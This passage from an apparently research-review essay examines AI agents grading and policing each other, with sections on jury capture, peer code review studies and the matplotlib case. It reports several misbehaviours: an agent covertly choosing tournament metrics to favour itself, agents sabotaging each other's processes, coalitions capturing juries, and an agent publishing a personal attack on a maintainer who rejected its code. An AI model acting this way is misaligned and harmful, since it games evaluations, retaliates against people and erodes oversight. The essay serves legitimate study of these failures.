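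The improved systems estimate each agent's reliability from its past reports, and each further false report lowers that estimate by more than the last. This growing penalty would also make repeated charges, like those in the jury example, do more damage to the accuser's reliability estimate. At the same rate of removing rule-breakers, the best system removed half as many rule-following agents as the simplest one.

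### Enforcement or retaliation?

Rule enforcement targets an agent for what it did to the shared work, while retaliation targets an agent for what it did to the retaliator. The same act can be both, since a cheat may respond to an accusation by exposing a real fraud in the accuser's own work.

The DeepMind studies can show whether a punished agent deserved its punishment, because the researchers can check whether a Lean proof is sound. They are less suited to showing why an agent brought a charge or voted for it. Nobody in the first study could impose a sanction, so neither enforcement nor retaliation by sanction was possible. In the follow-up, no honest agent was sanctioned before a coalition took over, so no retaliation of this kind against an honest critic succeeded in that period. Cheats may still have made unsuccessful attempts, which would show up as failed charges against the agents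 that had accused them.

When a coalition captured the juries, the honest agents it removed could have been its accusers, potential witnesses or rivals. To identify retaliation, a researcher would need to compare how often the coalition removed agents that had accused one of its members with how often it removed equally honest agents that had stayed silent. The comparison should also include honest agents that had accused someone outside the coalition, in case the coalition targeted accusers in general.

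Hyland-Wood and colleagues come closest to observing retaliation directly. They found that offenders in the simulated town later targeted the agents that had reported them. An offender that constantly attacks others will attack some of its accusers by chance, so the test of retaliation is how much more often it attacked them than it attacked comparable agents. These attacks were also crimes in a game, and a model might respond differently to a bad review of its work. When the host was dishonest, victims did not retaliate, although they could have proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents.

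Some experiments with games already separate retaliation from punishment for low contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had language models contribute to a common pool and then pay to punish each other. It reports separate measures of retaliation and of how strongly punishment fell on low contributors. The option to punish didn't increase contributions for models of any size. Applying this approach to peer grading would mean reporting separately how each judge's verdicts change with the quality of the work and how they change with the author's past verdicts on the judge.

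### Winning by choosing the test

Agents that agree to settle a dispute peacefully can still bias the result. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began killing each other's processes and locking each other's accounts. Each had only been following its own instructions, so at least the first attack was retaliation for deliberate obstruction that hadn't happened.

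With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of these conflicts ended by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the losing agents gave up the program and the tasks their own users had set them.

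Every measurement in such a tournament can be accurate. No score differs from anyone's honest opinion, so this isn't strategic grading in the strict sense, and a spot check of the scores or an honest jury would find nothing false. Rust may even have deserved to win, since speed is a reasonable criterion for a program. But a contestant who chooses the criteria gains an advantage. An organiser could prevent this by fixing the criteria before the work begins or by letting someone without an entry choose them.

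Peer graders face a similar problem whenever they write their own marking guide. An agent whose answers are long and careful could propose thoroughness as the main criterion and then grade everyone honestly by it.

### When nobody can check the answer

If a juror votes to clear a false Lean proof, a program or a careful reader can show that the vote was wrong. For an essay or a research idea, the panel's own opinion is often the only standard, and the panel may be unanimous and wrong. Newsroom America describes a paper in Wei and colleagues' study that a conference had rejected. All nine of the study's AI decision-makers recommended accepting it after reading AI reviews, but a majority agreed with the conference when they read the human reviews.

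The risk is greater if all the jurors run on one model. The jury calculation assumes that honest jurors always vote correctly, or at least that the others can outvote an occasional mistake. Kohli's mixed panel fell far short of nine independent votes, and copies of one model may do worse. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents on the same model independently gave a branch of their code the same name. Most of the evidence on agents that police each other comes from populations of this kind. The DeepMind studies used Gemini models, and the simulated town used Grok.

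An agent that is alone in spotting a problem also has to convince the rest of its group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each fact favouring the right one was known to only one member. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The first DeepMind study suggests that the difficulty of convincing others matters for fraud too, since most of its agents noticed nothing.

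Penalties for false reports make the dissenter's position worse. Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores depend on a separate judge to decide whether each report was true. If the panel's majority does this instead for essays, an agent that correctly points out a shared error will have its score lowered each time the majority disagrees, and its later warnings will count for less. An organiser might then expel the agent for its apparent record of false accusations. A rule meant to stop malicious accusers would then have the same effect as retaliation against an honest critic, even though no agent intended it.

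Asaria and colleagues avoid verdicts of guilt in their design for large populations of research agents. Agents called skeptics apply for computing funds to replicate or refute earlier results. They never exchange messages with the researchers whose work they check, and they keep the funding whether or not the result holds up. In the first deployment, which had about ten thousand agents, one lab reported a way to train language models with about 30% less computing power. Labs that had never been in contact tested the underlying claim and reached different answers. The system recorded the disagreement without punishing anyone, and the person in charge of funding opened a new call for proposals to settle it.

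## AI code review and incidents in use

Deployed AI agents most often grade each other's work in code review, where a verdict can later prove clearly right or wrong because the program either works or fails.

### From change to merge

The author agent edits a copy of the code, runs any available tests and opens a pull request. A reviewing agent reads the changed lines and leaves comments, and the author may revise. The change can then go into the main code if it meets a rule, which may require passing tests, one or more approvals, or both.

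A reviewing agent has little power if its approval doesn't count. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, whereas GitHub's reviewer can approve. GitHub can cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards, but only where a project has turned on protection. Without that protection, an agent could get a harmless version approved and then add something else, without any grader giving a false score.

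Agents' changes seem to get stuck at approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in the same repositories. Once someone other than the author had approved them, projects merged 95% of the agents' pull requests and 96% of the people's. But in one project, crewAI, only 31 of 283 agent pull requests got that approval, compared with 205 of 284 from people. The same deletion stalled at approval there under a bot account but was merged under a person's name. Bias or a policy on bots could explain this without strategic grading.

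The author agent's operator wants the change merged, and so does the company that sells the agent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), which covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests, reports that projects merged 82.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot. If one company sells both the author agent and the reviewing agent, a rejection makes its own product look worse. These commercial interests affect a model's verdicts only if its instructions or training reflect them. The maintainers have a more direct stake, since they spend time on reviews and have to deal with any faults they let in.

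### A fresh session or another model

The cheapest option is to have a model review its own work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on documents containing planted errors. A second review worked better in a fresh session than in the same session as the first. In a fresh session, the model can't see its earlier reasoning, but it may still make the same mistakes.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read a draft and wrote the final program, but couldn't run any code. The table shows how many final programs passed hidden tests.

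| Author of the draft | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When reviewing Claude's code, GPT-5.5 repaired three failing programs and broke 13 of 106 working ones. It also broke six of its own 83 working programs, so the damage to Claude's code was not necessarily sabotage. Claude broke five of GPT-5.5's working programs and three of its own. Each model broke the other's working code about twice as often as its own, although the counts are small and neither had anything to gain. The difference may arise because a reviewer finds its own approach easier to follow.

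The stronger model was also the better reviewer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a better one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own design, in which all reviewers see identical work but differ in ability.

In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran a small trial on a real code base in which a reviewer from another company checked 20 completed answers. A Claude model judged that the reviewer had raised an important point in eight of them. Xu and Chen also found that, in a simulated test, an earlier version of their software counted a favourable verdict as a completed review even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the text. Someone looking only at the verdicts could mistake such a fault for leniency.

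### Ten models review code for 140 projects

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested AI reviewers on code for 140 real Python projects. Ten models wrote features that the projects' developers had once added, and the developers' tests, which the models couldn't see, determined which versions worked. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta paired 109 faulty versions with working versions of the same features by that model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 versions without knowing who wrote them.

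The reviewers' 21,800 verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven models from Anthropic, Zhipu and Moonshot accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty versions. The three OpenAI models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the working versions. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the working version and rejected the faulty one in only 18.8% of pairs. The task was harder than ordinary review because each faulty version was code that its author had already submitted as finished. Reviewers nearly always ran their own tests, but no model's tests distinguished the two versions in more than 13% of pairs.

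Some reviewers were much more lenient towards their own mistakes.

| Reviewer | Own faulty code accepted | Other models' faulty code accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three OpenAI models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four models showed no clear difference. This leniency wasn't strategic, since the reviewers had no stake and didn't know who had written the code. A model that misunderstands a request when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when reviewing. The OpenAI models also rejected less of their own working code (14% to 34%, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'), so they were more likely to accept their own code whether or not it worked. Part of the gap could come from code that any reviewer would find convincing, which is why Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same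 answers.

Style can also produce self-preference in code. In Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), *Style, Not Self*, Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own short programs to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Google's Gemini, judging the same pairs, chose Haiku's 63% of the time. The difference disappeared once the researchers removed comments and type labels and renamed local variables. This was the only clear self-preference they found, and the programs averaged at most 20 lines. The same treatment might therefore not remove the larger differences in Cuadron and Gupta's study.

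Cuadron and Gupta found that wrongly accepting code did more damage than wrongly rejecting it. They gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. After an undetected mistake, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started the same request from the developers' own code. But when the researchers rejected working code at random, about 98% of the needless repairs left it working. Inflated grades are therefore more dangerous to the software than sabotage by false rejection, although a false rejection would still hurt an agent competing for a place.

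### What the records of deployed reviewers show

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests on GitHub. Among those that received comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. No automated reviewer in the sample had approved or rejected a change on its own, so these figures aren't approval rates.

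The gap also doesn't prove that the automated reviews were worse, because maintainers may spend their time on promising changes and leave the rest to software. Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments, since in 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated reviews, at most 30% of the comments raised a substantial problem. But they didn't run the same analysis on merged pull requests, where the comments may have been equally noisy. Rejection is also a poor measure of quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

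None of these studies measures retaliation or favour-trading between deployed reviewers. Chowdhury and colleagues mention the risk of products reviewing code from their own company, but they don't test whether those reviews are more lenient.

In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who reviewed code from several AI products became more lenient over time towards Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, about nine or ten percentage points. They may have grown used to AI code, or the code may have improved, so increasing leniency alone wouldn't be enough to show an exchange of favours. The samples were small, but the similar shifts are evidence against a special arrangement with any one product.

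A researcher could run a better test with GitHub's records by finding projects where Copilot criticised Codex's code and Codex later reviewed Copilot's, then comparing them with projects where a person criticised Codex's code equally harshly. To retaliate, the reviewer would need the earlier criticism in its memory or context, whereas an agent answering comments on its own pull request always has the criticism in its context.

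### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a human reviewer, Scott Shambaugh. He was a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own from a personal computer.

Shambaugh had found a possible speed-up in matplotlib and written it up as a practice task for new contributors. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent submitted code for it and Shambaugh closed the pull request. Matplotlib requires that a human understand each new piece of code, and the task was meant to teach human beginners.

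The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words and linked to it in the discussion of the closed request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of Shambaugh's four posts about the case, describes how the agent searched his past contributions and personal information for material. The agent's post called him insecure and prejudiced, and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". It later apologised in the discussion and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

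Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the speed-up varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code whoever had written it. Even so, about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

### How much the instructions explain

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, reply to comments and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (One line of the statement says "I did tell it what to say", apparently a slip for "did not".)

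The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to be an "asshole". Another line read "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", followed by advice to push back when necessary. The file did not mention attacking reviewers.

I think these instructions explain much of what happened. The agent had a blog, a habit of writing about its work, encouragement to fight back and nobody checking its posts. The instructions don't explain why it attacked Shambaugh's character instead of defending its code. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared. We also don't know which model wrote the post, because the operator switched between models from several companies.

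Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and that the attack came eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person was running the account by hand, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any time. The operator is anonymous, and the statement and the file may be invented.

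An experiment could measure the effect of the instructions by running the same agent with and without the combative lines. It should also vary whether the maintainer accepts the code, rejects it for a fault or rejects it because an AI wrote it. If attacks followed only the last kind of rejection, the agent would be reacting to exclusion rather than to a bad grade.

### Retaliation outside the scoring system

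The post harmed someone in return for a rejection, so it was retaliation even if the operator ordered it. It may also have been an attempt to get the code accepted, since Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into changing his mind. Contributors to matplotlib don't score its maintainers, so the agent had no grade to give him and instead attacked his reputation outside the project.

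Hiding the author's identity would have removed the stated reason for the rejection, but the maintainers would still have found the speed-up too fragile. They also couldn't have enforced a rule requiring human involvement without knowing who or what submitted the code. Hiding the reviewer's name might have protected Shambaugh personally, but the agent could still have attacked the project or guessed who rejected its code.

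A better way of combining scores, such as an impartial rule or one that discards extreme scores, wouldn't have helped either, because the agent published a blog post and gave no scores. eBay could stop sellers from retaliating by barring them from leaving negative ratings for buyers, but matplotlib had no control over the agent's website. The agent's operator did, and could have required approval before the agent published anything about a named person. Shambaugh also wants rules that make agents identifiable and hold their operators responsible.

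Such attacks could affect grading even if they rarely succeed. A volunteer gains little from rejecting any one mediocre change, so even a small risk of public abuse may persuade them to merge or ignore it. Fear would then inflate grades, but someone reading the records would see only a generous reviewer or an unanswered request.

If Shambaugh's account is right, an agent with fairly ordinary instructions can research and publish a personal attack after a rejection. One case can't show how often this happens, because it would look the same whether one rejection in a hundred leads to an attack or one in a million. To estimate the rate, someone would have to search a large sample of rejections for hostile responses. The roughly 7,300 pull requests in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that projects closed without merging could provide such a sample. The search would also have to cover quieter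 retaliation, because a reviewing agent that became slightly harsher after receiving a bad review would not make the news.
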